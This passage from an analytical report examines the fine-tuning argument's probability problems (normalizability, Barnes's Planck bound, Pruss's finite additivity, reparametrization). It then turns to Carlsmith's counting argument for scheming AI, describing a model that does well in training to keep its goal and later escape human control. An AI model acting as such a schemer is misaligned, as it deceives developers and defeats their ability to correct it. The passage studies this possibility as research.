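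Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks (2021), in *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?*, reject the stronger claim. They find attempts to force an infinite range into a finite one unconvincing, and think that Barnes and Collins both do what McGrew and colleagues criticized. Their example is a negative value of *G*, which would make gravity repel. Empty space would then be violently unstable, so a universe like ours could not exist. This shows that a negative *G* does not permit life, but not that *G* could not have been negative. They consider constants more fundamental than theories, which are abstractions that physicists revise to fit the constants, so they think only mathematics should restrict the possible values.

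Barnes has the stronger argument on one point, since it is hard to say what the Higgs vacuum expectation value would be without a Higgs field, and a Higgs field is part of a theory. But a constant can get its meaning from a theory even if the theory sets no limits on its value. For example, we know what a mass of ten Planck masses is, even though we cannot calculate how a particle with that mass would behave.

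The bound would also move if the theory changed. A quantum theory of gravity might describe particles beyond the Planck mass, or it might fix some of the constants. Barnes accepts this, and says that each advance in fundamental physics will give us a new opportunity to ask what we should expect if there is no designer. Meanwhile, he says, we should use the best theories we have. This is reasonable, but it makes the probability depend on the current state of physics, as Collins's range did. Barnes's range is less arbitrary in one respect, because it ends at a scale that physicists identified for other reasons and cannot move at will.

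### How even should the weight be?

A finite range does not settle how to spread the weight inside it. Colyvan and colleagues anticipated an appeal to the laws of physics and said that it begs the question without an independent argument for the shape of the distribution. The table below shows how much the shape matters in the Higgs case. In it, *x* is *v*² divided by the square of the Planck mass. Only the even weighting over *v*² comes from Barnes's calculation; the others are added here.

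| Weighting between 0 and the Planck scale | Probability of the life-permitting range |
|---|---|
| Proportional to *x*, so that values near the Planck scale get most | 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| Even over *v*² (Barnes) | 9 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Even over *v* | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Proportional to *x*⁻⁰·⁹ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Even over the logarithm of *x*, starting at *x* = 10⁻⁴⁰ | 3% |

Barnes uses *v*² because, in quantum theory, its observed value includes contributions from the fields around it. Calculations put these at about the square of the Planck mass. The contributions to *ρ* are likewise about as large as the Planck density. For the observed values to be so small, the contributions must cancel almost perfectly against another term. So physicists regard the Planck scale as the natural size for both quantities. Barnes calls his even weighting conservative because he could have argued for a distribution that peaks at the Planck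 scale, as in the first row.

He also has a reason to reject the last row. An even weighting over the logarithm has an infinite total if the range goes down to zero, so it needs a lowest value, which the theory does not provide. Barnes prefers distributions that do not bring in a second special mass besides the Planck mass. Weightings proportional to a power of *x* meet this condition if the power is above −1. He notes that only powers very close to −1 make much difference, and the table partly supports this. Even with *x*⁻⁰·⁹, the life-permitting range has a probability of one in ten thousand. Anyone who accepts the Planck bound and this preference can therefore conclude that the probability is small, though not that it is 10⁻³³.

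Pure numbers need separate treatment, because some of them could be arbitrarily large. Barnes denies that the principle of indifference requires an even weighting for them. Physicists usually expect such numbers to be of "order unity", meaning not very far from one. Barnes cites the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who explain that when physicists guess the form of an equation from its units, the missing factor is usually a combination of a few geometric numbers such as 2 and π. These are as likely to divide as to multiply, so the result tends to stay near one.

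A distribution of this kind can cover an infinite range. For example, we could spread half the probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, and the other half over all larger numbers so that their inverses are evenly spread between 0 and 1. (This example is not Barnes's own.) The total probability is one, and a ratio and its inverse have the same distribution. This avoids the contradiction that McGrew and colleagues derived, because it does not give equal intervals equal probability. They would reply that it is one choice among infinitely many.

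#### Letting the scale vary

Díaz-Pachón and colleagues try to choose a probability distribution by a general rule that doesn't require a finite range. Entropy measures how much uncertainty a distribution leaves, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the distribution with the most entropy, given what we know. Over a finite interval, if we know nothing else, this is the uniform distribution. Over all positive numbers with a known average, it is an exponential distribution, which falls by the same factor over every step of equal length. The method extends the principle of indifference to ranges where a uniform distribution is impossible.

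Nobody knows the average, and we cannot infer it from the observed value of the constant, because observers can only find a value that permits life. The proposed method is to try every possible average and keep the one that makes the life-permitting range most probable. This gives an upper limit on that range's probability. Under this method, the tuning counts as fine if the limit is tiny and coarse otherwise.

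The degree of tuning they find depends on the quantity. For the ratio of *G* to the square of the Hubble constant (the rate of cosmic expansion), they use a life-permitting range that extends about one part in 10⁶⁰ on either side of the actual value. This gives an upper limit of about 0.74 × 10⁻⁶⁰, so the tuning is extremely fine. For the size of the density ripples in the early universe, which later grew into galaxies, they use a life-permitting range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. This gives an upper limit of about 0.70, so the tuning is coarse.

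The same method gives a very different answer from Barnes's for the Higgs value, though the paper does not apply it there. The upper life-permitting limit on *v*² is nearly 17 times the lower one, and the probability of landing between them can be as high as 0.79, depending on the average. Barnes gets 10⁻³³ because he ties the scale of the distribution to the Planck mass, whereas the maximum-entropy method allows any scale. The improbability of life-permitting values therefore depends on the assumption that *v* should have been about as large as the Planck mass, although an upper limit of 0.79 does not show that those values were probable.

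The method has arbitrary steps of its own. If a ratio can be negative as well as positive, maximum entropy gives a bell curve. The upper limit is 1 if the centre of the curve can lie anywhere, but it becomes tiny again if the centre is fixed at zero to favour neither sign. The paper gives reasons for fixing the centre at zero, but that choice changes the verdict from coarse to fine.

#### Hossenfelder's charge of circularity

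In physics, naturalness is the assumption that constants should be near the Planck scale, or near one in suitable units. Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, argues that it is circular because the conclusion depends on the distribution assumed. Physicists typically assume, often without saying so, that a pure number comes from a distribution about one unit wide, and conclude that a number such as 10⁻¹⁴ is improbable. If they had assumed a width of 10⁻¹⁴, a number of that size would have been typical.

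If a physicist objects that a distribution with a width of 10⁻¹⁴ is itself fine-tuned, Hossenfelder replies that we must then ask how probable that distribution is, and so on without end, unless we simply declare one distribution better than the others. Bayesian methods do not help, in her view, because they move the choice into the priors. We have observed only one set of laws, so we cannot check a distribution over laws against a sample. She also rejects the idea that numbers near one are more common in mathematics, citing the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional algebraic structures with sizes from about 8,000 to about 10⁵⁴.

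Hossenfelder's target is the use of naturalness to select new theories in physics. She explicitly leaves fine-tuning for life aside, saying that it rests on a different logic, so applying her charge to Barnes is a further step, though a short one, since he justifies his distributions by naturalness. The charge is strongest against his treatment of pure numbers, where the width of about one is the assumption itself. For *v* and *ρ* he has an independent reason for the width, because our theories fail beyond the Planck scale, but he has no independent reason to think that the weight inside the range is not concentrated near zero. His preference for distributions without a second special mass is a preference for simplicity, which Hossenfelder would call another postulate.

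The calculations about quantum contributions do not close this gap. Hossenfelder accepts that the observed Higgs mass is very sensitive to the values of constants at high energies, but she points out that the change is hypothetical, since nothing in nature varies the constants. Sensitivity implies improbability only if we add a probability distribution over the values the constants might have had. For a gas in a box, physicists can justify assigning equal probabilities to equal regions of possible states partly because the motion of the molecules eventually erases traces of the gas's starting state, but no known process has randomized the constants in this way.

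Hossenfelder gives an example of such an assumption going wrong. Opponents of the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun argued that the stars would then appear to shift during the year, unless they were absurdly far away. They assumed that the distances to the stars should be similar to the distances between the planets. The stars are that far away, and we now know how their typical distances came about. Like McGrew and colleagues, she accepts such probabilities where astronomers have statistics to base them on.

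Naturalness has a mixed record in particle physics. Hossenfelder credits it with one successful prediction, the charm quark, and lists three failures. Two of the failures are the mass of the Higgs boson and the cosmological constant, which correspond to the two quantities behind Barnes's 10⁻¹²³. A defender can say that this is just what fine-tuning means, since the values are wildly improbable if they arose by chance. A critic can say that a distribution that failed so badly twice was a poor guide to the values. The measurements cannot settle the dispute, because we would expect the same mismatch on either reading.

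### Would the objection make physics untestable?

Barnes responds to such doubts by arguing that physicists need distributions over constants. Suppose that one theory allows a constant to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, while a rival theory contains a symmetry that fixes it at exactly 0.5. An early experiment finds 0.45 ± 0.2. This result has a probability of 0.4 under the first theory and 1 under the second, so it favours the second by a factor of only 2.5. A better experiment finds 0.50002 ± 0.00005, which has a probability of 0.0001 under the first theory, so the factor rises to 10,000. The example is from Barnes, with the factors worked out here.

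The comparison needs a distribution for the free constant. We find the probability of the data on the first theory by averaging over all the values the constant might have, weighted by how probable each value was before the experiment. If the constant could be any real number and no distribution is justified, there is no average to take. Barnes therefore argues that the objection applies to any data and any theory with free constants, and that if it is sound then "we have bigger problems than fine-tuning". He calls the concerns of McGrew and colleagues and of Colyvan and colleagues perfectly legitimate, but says they have identified the conditions under which a theory is untestable. Since our theories are testable, he concludes, there must be some way to justify a distribution with a finite total.

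This proves less than it seems to, because much of testing survives without a finite total. Suppose we give every real value of a constant the same weight *c*, which statisticians call an improper prior because the total is infinite. After a measurement, the probability density at a value *a* is

*c* × *L*(*a*) / (the integral of *c* × *L* over all values),

where *L*(*a*) is the probability of the measured result if the constant equals *a*. The *c* above the line cancels the *c* below it. As long as *L* itself has a finite integral, as it does if the measurement picks out a limited region, the result is an ordinary distribution whose total is one. Barnes concedes that measuring a constant often works in this way.

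The next step, which is not his, is that once we have measured the constant, the theory gives ordinary probabilities for every later experiment. One laboratory measures *G*, and we can then use Newton's theory to predict what other laboratories should find with different weights at different distances. A different result would count against the theory, even though nobody had ever assigned a normalizable distribution to *G*. Hossenfelder similarly says that physicists do not begin by defining a probability distribution over a whole space of values when they are going to need only one of them.

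Calculating the probability of the first measurement, before we know anything about the constant, does require a finite total. Barnes's example with the symmetry depends on such a probability, and physicists do make comparisons of that kind. A critic who accepts these comparisons for a constant with an unlimited range has to explain where the distribution comes from, and on this point Barnes's reply succeeds. But a critic can also say that the comparisons are only as good as their priors and still regard Newton's theory as thoroughly tested.

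The fine-tuning argument cannot use the kind of testing that works with an improper prior. It depends on how probable life-permitting constants were before we had any information about their values, so the observation that they permit life has to serve as the first measurement. If we measure the constants first, the probability that they permit life is then close to one, whether or not there is a designer.

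## Can the argument survive by changing the rules of probability?

Pruss keeps the infinite range and the equal weights but gives up countable additivity. Craig, borrowing a distinction from Jason Waller, calls this a mathematical solution to the normalizability problem, and calls Barnes's and Collins's proposals to make the range finite pragmatic solutions. A defender can accept both kinds of solution. Collins prefers his illuminated range but, according to Craig, is also happy to give up countable additivity.

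Pruss asks whether a reasonable person's credences, or degrees of belief, have to obey Kolmogorov's axioms. He thinks the axioms are too crude even in simple cases. Suppose that X is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The probability that X is exactly 1/2 is zero, although X could be 1/2. The probability that X is the largest whole number is also zero, but this is impossible because there is no largest whole number. We should surely be more confident that X is not the largest whole number than that it is not 1/2, but the probabilities don't show the difference.

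### A blast in infinite space

In his main example, you learn that a bomb will explode tomorrow somewhere in an infinite universe, and nothing favours one place over another. We can divide the universe into blocks of equal size, with the Earth and a large buffer zone around it in the first block. All the blocks deserve the same credence, so the proof for the half-line applies, and no countably additive probability fits. Yet it seems clear that you needn't worry.

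Pruss supports this by comparing a blast within a thousand miles of the Earth with one somewhere in the Andromeda Galaxy. The nearby blast is less than 10⁻⁴⁴ times as likely, however large the universe is. It would therefore be rational to accept a bet that pays a dollar if the blast is in Andromeda and costs up to 10⁴⁴ dollars if it is near the Earth. A bet that pays the dollar for a blast anywhere more than a thousand miles away is better still. Repeating the comparison with larger and larger regions shows that it is rational to bet against a nearby blast at any finite odds.

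He also describes a two-step game. You pay $100 if the blast is within a thousand miles of the Earth and receive $1 if it is not. Before deciding whether to play, you learn whether the blast will be within 10¹⁰⁰ miles.

- If it will be, the blast is somewhere in a finite sphere, so ordinary probability applies. The chance that it is within a thousand miles is about 10⁻²⁹¹, and you should play.
- If it won't be, you are certain to win, and you should play.

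You should play no matter what you hear, so it seems you should also agree to play before you hear it. Someone who disagreed would have to strain to hear the announcement in a noisy room, even though they knew they would play whatever it said. The same reasoning works if the loss is a billion dollars, so your credence in a nearby blast must be lower than any positive number.

Such credences can also support a hypothesis. Pruss thinks that if the blast hits a large city, and the Earth is the only populated place in the universe, we should conclude that somebody aimed it. We could reach this conclusion without probabilities that obey Kolmogorov's axioms.

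He applies this reasoning to constants by arguing that, if nothing favours one interval over another of equal length, any particular interval becomes less likely as the range of possible values grows. If *K* has to be below 1,000, the life-permitting range from 8.0 to 20.2 has a probability of 1.22%, and removing the limit should lower that probability. Collins argues similarly, with Craig's endorsement, that the fine-tuning argument gets stronger as a finite comparison range gets wider, so it would be strange if it lost all its force when the range became infinite.

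This reasoning works for any finite life-permitting range, however wide. Pruss therefore accepts that coarse-tuning is good evidence too, a consequence that McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup presented as absurd. But *Cosmological Fine-Tuning Arguments*, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Waller's book, remarks that nobody would be discussing the life-permitting range if it had turned out to be finite but quite large. Pruss can reply that this lack of interest might have been a mistake.

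In the blast case, however, we are told that the process selecting the location is unbiased. Pruss assumes that no process selects *K*, so treating equal intervals as equally likely applies the principle of indifference. The blast case does not justify applying it here.

### Would you bet on an enormous constant?

Pruss admits that his conclusion sounds odd when stated as a bet. You know only that *K* is positive, and you pay $10,000 to play. If *K* is below 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, you lose your money. If not, you get it back with an extra dollar. His reasoning makes this a good bet, but few people would take it.

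He suggests that people refuse partly because they dislike risk and a dollar is hardly worth winning. He then considers a variant in which your opponent stakes $1 and wins if *K* is below 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, while you win if *K* is in the next stretch of length 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Otherwise, you both get your money back. Your stretch is 10⁹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ times as long as your opponent's, so this seems a good game to play, and the original game is even better because you win it in more cases.

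People may also refuse because they think there is a fair chance that *K* is below 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. If they have no good reason to think so, Pruss says, we should ignore this belief. If they do have a good reason, we can give a finite range a probability above zero, and the normalizability objection fails. One possible reason is that all the other constants are below this number in natural units. Pruss doubts this argument because induction from some things to others may require a common origin, which the constants may not have.

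This dilemma is effective against the claim that no probability exists. But if we do have reason to give *K* a probability of, say, 90% of being below 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, we still don't know how much of that 90% belongs between 8.0 and 20.2. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup's complaint that there are infinitely many distributions to choose from then applies again. (The 90% is an invented figure.)

### What finite additivity allows

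If we require only finite additivity and keep Kolmogorov's other two axioms, there is a probability on the half-line that doesn't change when we shift a set along it. It also agrees with the limit, as *L* grows, of the fraction of (0, *L*) that the set fills, whenever that limit exists. Every finite interval has probability zero and the whole half-line has probability one. This is no longer a contradiction, because no finite number of unit intervals covers the half-line.

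Infinite sets can have any probability. For example, the set made up of the first tenth of every unit interval has probability 1/10. If that set were the life-permitting range for a constant, it would hardly support a design argument. Pruss notes that a life-permitting range supports one only if it lies within a finite interval or is spread very thinly along the line.

Some of these probabilities are arbitrary. For example, the set of values from 1 to 10, from 100 to 1,000 and so on has no limiting share, so finitely additive rules allow it any probability between about 9% and about 91%. This doesn't affect the fine-tuning argument as long as the life-permitting range is finite.

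Pruss gives two reasons for thinking that we may drop countable additivity. The first is that we cannot require additivity for all infinite collections. The numbers from 0 to 1 are uncountable, meaning that no list, even an endless one, contains them all. Under the uniform distribution, each number has probability zero, but together they have probability one. If the intuition that the parts should add up to the whole fails here, Pruss sees no reason to trust it for infinite lists.

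Second, Pruss knows of a good argument for finite additivity that doesn't seem to extend to infinite lists. A bookmaker can sell anyone who violates finite additivity a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives *A* a credence of 1/2, *B* a credence of 1/3, and "*A* or *B*" a credence of 2/3, although *A* and *B* cannot both happen. They should be willing to buy a $1 ticket on *A* for 50 cents and one on *B* for 33 cents, and to sell a $1 ticket on "*A* or *B*" for 67 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor loses 16 cents. The bets in Pruss's paper don't quite work, because the bettor comes out 11 cents ahead if neither *A* nor *B* happens.

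Howson (2024) points out a similar argument for countable additivity in *Beyond finite additivity*. Suppose a lottery has one ticket for every whole number, each with the same chance of winning. Somebody who thinks each ticket has probability zero should be willing to promise, for nothing, to pay $1 if ticket 1 wins, $1 if ticket 2 wins, and so on. One ticket will win, so they are certain to lose $1. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti nevertheless rejected countable additivity, because he thought it wrong to forbid a uniform distribution over such a lottery.

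One might object that nobody can make infinitely many bets. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, argues that a standard case against Dutch books of this kind is too quick, because it fails to distinguish different senses in which a sequence of random quantities can converge. Even if the argument is valid, though, Pruss has a reply to it. We could ask for a similar promise for every point between 0 and 1, and someone who accepts the uniform distribution would be certain to lose $1 there too. Defenders of countable additivity have to explain why an endless list of bets is a fair test and an uncountable collection is not. (This reply is an extension of his argument, not one he gives.)

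The McGrews raised further objections at a workshop at Notre Dame in April 2003 and in conversation. Timothy McGrew worried that giving up countable additivity would mean losing statistical tools such as the central limit theorem, according to which the sum of many independent random quantities approaches a bell curve. The usual proof of that theorem needs countable additivity. Pruss replies that a more informative theorem, which limits how far the sum can be from a bell curve, also holds under finite additivity. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the bell curve's error in the probability of exceeding any given total is at most about 0.8 percentage points. The loss to practical statistics therefore seems modest.

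The exchange continued in a 2005 symposium on the fine-tuning argument in *Philosophia Christi*, which included essays by Collins and by Pruss. McGrew and McGrew (2005) responded to both in *On the rational reconstruction of the fine-tuning argument*, so they did not think Pruss's change of rules had settled the matter.

### Certain whatever you learn

The statistician Lester Dubins found a more serious problem, which Howson calls strongly paradoxical. In one common version of the example, somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they hold de Finetti's lottery and announce the winning number. If it lands tails, they announce number 1 with probability 1/2, number 2 with probability 1/4, number 3 with probability 1/8 and so on.

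Suppose they announce the number 7. This had probability zero if the coin landed heads and 1/128 if it landed tails, so by Bayes' theorem you should be certain of tails. But any other number would have led you to the same conclusion. Before the announcement, you gave tails a probability of 1/2, even though you knew you would soon be certain of it.

Normally, an event's probability lies within the range of its probabilities given each possible answer to a question. Probabilities that break this rule are called non-conglomerable. Here the probability of tails is 1/2, but its probability given each number is 1. Betting on these probabilities also loses money. Before the number is announced, you would pay 49 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Afterwards you would sell it for a cent, whatever the number was, so you are certain to lose 48 cents.

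The two-step game assumes that if you would make the same choice after every possible announcement, you should make it now. Dubins's example shows that this assumption can fail under finite additivity. It holds in Pruss's game because there are only two possible announcements, and with finitely many announcements the overall probability is always a weighted average of the probabilities given each one.

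It causes much more trouble for the design argument that he wants to defend. Replace heads with the hypothesis that *K* came about by chance, with equal weight for every unit interval. Replace tails with some rival hypothesis that gives the first interval a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on. Start with odds of a million to one against the rival, then measure *K*. Whichever interval it is in, you have to become certain that the rival beats chance. (This application is worked out here, not taken from Pruss or Howson.)

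This result does not depend on life or design. A chance hypothesis with equal weights over an infinite range loses to any rival that gives the observed interval a positive probability. A defender may be right to conclude that the chance hypothesis is a bad one. But we knew before looking at any universe that it would lose, so the discovery that life needs a finite range of values adds nothing to the case against it.

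### Infinitesimals

Another way to change the rules is to let probabilities be infinitesimal instead of zero. Mathematicians have consistent theories of such numbers. We could give every unit interval the same infinitesimal probability *i*. The life-permitting range from 8.0 to 20.2 would then have probability 12.2*i*, and the range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ would have about 10¹⁰*i*. The second probability is about 820 million times the first, so fine-tuning would again be better evidence than coarse-tuning.

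Pruss credits Timothy McGrew with showing that giving every unit interval the same positive probability *i* is inconsistent if we keep countable additivity. The half-line consists of the unit intervals, so its probability is *i* + *i* + *i* + …. It also consists of the intervals (0, 2], (2, 4], (4, 6] and so on, so its probability is 2*i* + 2*i* + 2*i* + …, which is twice as much. Only zero equals twice itself, but the total has to be at least *i*.

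McGrew also suggested using infinitesimals to distinguish the improbable from the impossible, so that X = 1/2 would have a probability of *i* instead of zero. Pruss argues that this leads to the same contradiction when we add up the probabilities that X is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. He concludes that infinitesimals don't help either side.

He also tries a range with an infinite end point. The extended number systems contain infinite numbers, so we could pick one, *k*, and spread probability evenly from 0 to *k*. Each unit interval would get 1/*k*, which is infinitesimal. But physics uses ordinary numbers, and none of them lies between *k* − 1 and *k*, so that interval should have probability zero, not 1/*k*. If we allowed *K* to be infinite, we would also have no good reason to stop at *k* rather than at 2*k*.

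The mathematician Vieri Benci and the philosophers Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers have since developed a consistent theory, called non-Archimedean probability, that replaces countable additivity with a different rule for infinite sums. They take an event's share of the outcomes in finite sets, then apply a special kind of limit as the sets grow, which keeps the infinitesimal differences that an ordinary limit discards. In a lottery over the whole numbers, an infinite number, α, serves as the number of tickets, and each ticket has probability 1/α.

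McGrew's contradiction disappears because the two sums no longer have the same number of terms. If the tickets are our unit intervals, the first sum has α terms of 1/α each. The second has α/2 terms of 2/α each, so both sums equal one.

The theory gives up the rule that shifting a set leaves its probability exactly the same. Moving the half-line one unit to the right gives the set of all values above 1, which lacks the first unit interval and so has probability 1 − 1/α instead of 1. This seems a minor loss, since every unit interval still has the same probability. The theory also leaves some choices open, such as whether the even numbers have a probability of exactly 1/2 or one infinitesimally different.

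A defender can therefore recover the intuition that narrowness matters, but it makes little difference to the conclusion. The probability of life-permitting constants without a designer is infinitesimal in both the narrow case and the wide case. So even with the earlier invented figures of a million to one against a designer and a one in a billion chance that a designer would make life possible, the probability that there is no designer becomes infinitesimal in both cases. The two results differ by less than any ordinary positive number, so anyone who found the coarse-tuning argument absurd will still find it absurd.

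### Weights that don't add up to one

A defender might also use the equal weights as an improper prior, without turning them into a probability. The weight *c* cancels when we measure a constant, but Barnes points out that it doesn't cancel when we calculate how probable the data were on the theory as a whole, which we need to compare theories.

Take Barnes's rival theories again, one with a free constant and one that fixes it at 0.5, but let the free constant have any value. The rival gives the more precise measurement a probability of 1, and the theory with the free constant gives it 0.0001*c*. If *c* is 1, the result favours the rival by a factor of 10,000. If *c* is 10,000, it favours neither. Every choice of *c* describes the same equal weighting, so nothing tells us which to use. (The figures with an unlimited range are an adaptation of Barnes's example.)

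The same happens with the constants and life. If there is no designer, the life-permitting range of *K* gets a weight of 12.2*c*, which we would have to compare with the probability that a designer would make life possible. That probability doesn't contain *c*, so *c* doesn't cancel. It does cancel when we compare the narrow range with the wide one, leaving the factor of 820 million, but this factor only measures how much smaller one range is than the other.

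Barnes follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who traced many paradoxes of infinity to taking a limit without specifying how it is approached. Here, the factor of 820 million remains if we compare the narrow range with the wide one at each finite bound and then let the bound grow, but it disappears if we let the bound grow first. Jaynes advised treating an infinite set only as the limit of a definite sequence of finite sets, and Barnes takes this as a reason to look for bounds in the theories themselves.

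The ratio between chance and design, by contrast, has no finite limit, because the probability of getting life-permitting constants by chance goes to zero as the bound grows. Its size depends on the bound we choose, so the problem of the comparison range remains.

### Rewriting the constant

All these proposals assume that equal intervals of *K* deserve equal weight. Pruss ends by admitting that he cannot justify this, because we could rewrite the law with *e*^(−*K*) as its constant instead. That constant has a finite range, so the axioms would not need changing, but we could also rewrite the law in many other ways.

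The table gives the probability that *K* falls in the life-permitting range, 8.0 to 20.2, under a uniform distribution on each of several quantities in turn. Each quantity runs from 0 to 1 as *K* runs over the positive numbers, or from 1 to 0 for the exponentials. Only the first quantity is Pruss's; the others and the figures are added here.

| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Life-permitting values | Probability |
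|---|---|---|
| *e*^(−*K*) | about 0 to 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| *K*/(1 + *K*) | 0.889 to 0.953 | 6.4% |
| *K*/(12 + *K*) | 0.400 to 0.627 | 23% |
| *K*¹⁰/(12.7¹⁰ + *K*¹⁰) | 0.010 to 0.990 | 98% |
| *e*^(−10*K*) | about 0 to 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³³% |

Each quantity carries the same information as *K*, since we can calculate either from the other. As Pruss says, we can make almost any life-permitting range look like nearly all of the possible values or nearly none of them.

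Some of these quantities look contrived, and the fourth plainly is, because its formula includes the life-permitting range. Pruss hopes that simplicity might help us choose, and thinks that ordinary science probably needs an intuition about simplicity anyway. Barnes likewise uses the theory to determine which form is simplest, often with help from its symmetries. He adds, correctly, that equal weights for *K* and equal weights for a rewritten version can't both represent what we know, but this doesn't tell us which one does. He accepts that we can't say much more without looking at particular theories.

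Barnes also reports a reply from Collins. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism correctly to one part in a billion. Rewriting the theory could make even this success look trivial, so taking such rewriting seriously would undermine much more than the fine-tuning argument.

The reply is weaker than it looks. If two theories each predict a definite value, rewriting the quantity doesn't change the probability either theory gives to a particular instrument reading, so we can still say that quantum electrodynamics did better than a rival that predicted a different value. Rewriting changes the answer only when we compare a theory with a blind guess over a range of values, because we then have to decide what counts as spreading the probability evenly. The fine-tuning argument has no rival that predicts a definite value, since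 its chance hypothesis is a blind guess.

The maximum-entropy method of Díaz-Pachón and colleagues has the same difficulty. By this report's calculations, it gives the life-permitting range a probability of at most 33% when applied to *K* with an unknown average, and at most 60% when applied to *K*². *Sometimes size does not matter* (2022), which defends the method, lists this lack of invariance among the objections and argues that the method avoids the problem.

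Changing the axioms still leaves the result dependent on which quantity gets equal weight. If we spread a finitely additive probability evenly over *K*, the range from 8.0 to 20.2 has a probability of zero, but an even spread over *K*/(1 + *K*) gives it 6.4% and obeys all of Kolmogorov's axioms. Infinite ranges can produce opposite answers. If life needed *K* to be above 1, a finitely additive even spread over *K* would give the life-permitting range a probability of one, while the same spread over 1/*K* would give it zero, because the life-permitting values of 1/*K* all lie between 0 and 1. Pruss's change of rules removes the contradiction in spreading equal weight over an infinite range, but a defender still has to explain why *K* should get the equal weight.

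## What does the goal-counting argument for scheming claim?

The goal-counting argument is about AI models rather than universes. Its premise is that far more possible goals would make a model a schemer than would not. This premise depends on how developers train models.

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by a fixed procedure with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers start with random parameters and run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes them in small steps that reduce the network's error. For a language model, the error at first measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Later, people or programs give the model's behaviour a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the parameters, and the reward depends only on behaviour, so two models with different goals get the same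 reward if they behave the same way.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether advanced models might do well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to perform. Several kinds of model would get a high reward:

- A *training saint* has the goal that the developers are rewarding, which is to collect gold coins during the episode.
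- A *misgeneralized* model has some other goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training, such as collecting shiny yellow things. (The yellow things are an invented example.)
- A *reward-seeker* has the goal of getting the reward itself.
- A *schemer* has a goal that reaches beyond the episode, such as making as many paperclips as possible over all time. It collects coins because it expects this to help it gain power later.

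A schemer might reason that if it neglected the coins, SGD would change its parameters and perhaps its goal. By doing well, it could keep its goal until it had a chance to escape human control. Carlsmith is not sure this would work, since SGD keeps adjusting a model after it begins to scheme. The strategy also requires the model to understand that it is in training and to expect enough power later to make the effort worthwhile.

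### The strict argument and the hazy argument

Carlsmith sets out the counting argument in four steps, here slightly reworded:

1. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get a high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode and still get a high reward, provided that scheming is a good strategy.
3. In this sense, there are more schemers that get a high reward than non-schemers that do.
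4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect SGD to select a schemer.

He calls the step from 3 to 4 the strict counting argument, and does not endorse it as it stands. The most natural way to make sense of it is to assume that SGD is equally likely to select any individual model that gets a high reward. SGD would then be more likely to select a schemer than a non-schemer, because there are more schemers. But schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which models SGD selects, so it might favour one class as a whole.

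Carlsmith gives the analogy of a man called Bob who went to a restaurant in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we spread probability evenly over the restaurants, there is a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food. If we spread it evenly over the two cuisines, the chance is 50%. (Carlsmith doesn't give these percentages.) When we don't know which food Bob likes, Carlsmith is tempted to move closer to 50%, though he thinks the number of restaurants still has some relevance. Rewriting the constant *K* raised the same difficulty.

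Carlsmith also makes what he calls the hazy counting argument. If scheming is a good strategy, there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get a high reward. So unless we have further reason to think training won't select a schemer, we should give substantive weight to the possibility that it will. He calls this argument "unprincipled and informal", but says it is the one that actually moves him.

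The number of goals still matters in the hazy version because it determines which possibilities deserve attention. For example, a model might do well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises. Carlsmith would not give this possibility significant weight just because nobody has ruled it out, since it depends on one peculiar goal, whereas a great many goals could lead to scheming. He also worries that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously.

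Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming, but only for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and has been trained with standard methods on varied, long tasks in the real world. He says some version of the counting argument underlies most of the other arguments for scheming that he finds compelling. In a footnote he adds that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so "count" is a loose word for what should be a measure.

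### Car parts and selection

Carlsmith explains how counting arguments can go wrong with a comparison he first heard from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but engineers still build cars. Similarly, almost no settings of a network's parameters produce a working chatbot, but SGD finds settings that do. The counting argument partly accounts for this because it is limited to models that get a high reward, but it works only if training does not distinguish much between those models.

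Carlsmith illustrates the power of selection with an invented ratio. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals, or about 10³⁰, for every goal that a non-schemer could have. If SGD picked a goal at random, it would almost certainly pick a schemer-like one. But if each step of SGD can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome the ratio. He reports an informal estimate that a large training run may take more than a million steps.

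This only helps if training pushes against schemers. A hundred halvings would do nothing if schemers and non-schemers got exactly the same reward and SGD had no other tendency to favour either. Carlsmith thinks training might push against schemers because they have to do extra reasoning to work out that doing well in training serves their goal, look out for chances to escape, and avoid developers' traps. In his toy calculation, a network can carry out about 10,000 steps of computation in a row for each input, and a schemer spends ten of them, or 0.1% of the available computation, deciding to perform well.

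However, a schemer can have a simpler goal, which takes up fewer parameters. Carlsmith estimates that storing even a complicated concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a very large model's parameters, so he guesses that the simpler goal does not make up for the schemer's extra reasoning. He warns that it is unclear how well this calculation applies to real models, but it shows that the number of possible goals matters much less if we know something about what training favours.

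### A parody about overfitting

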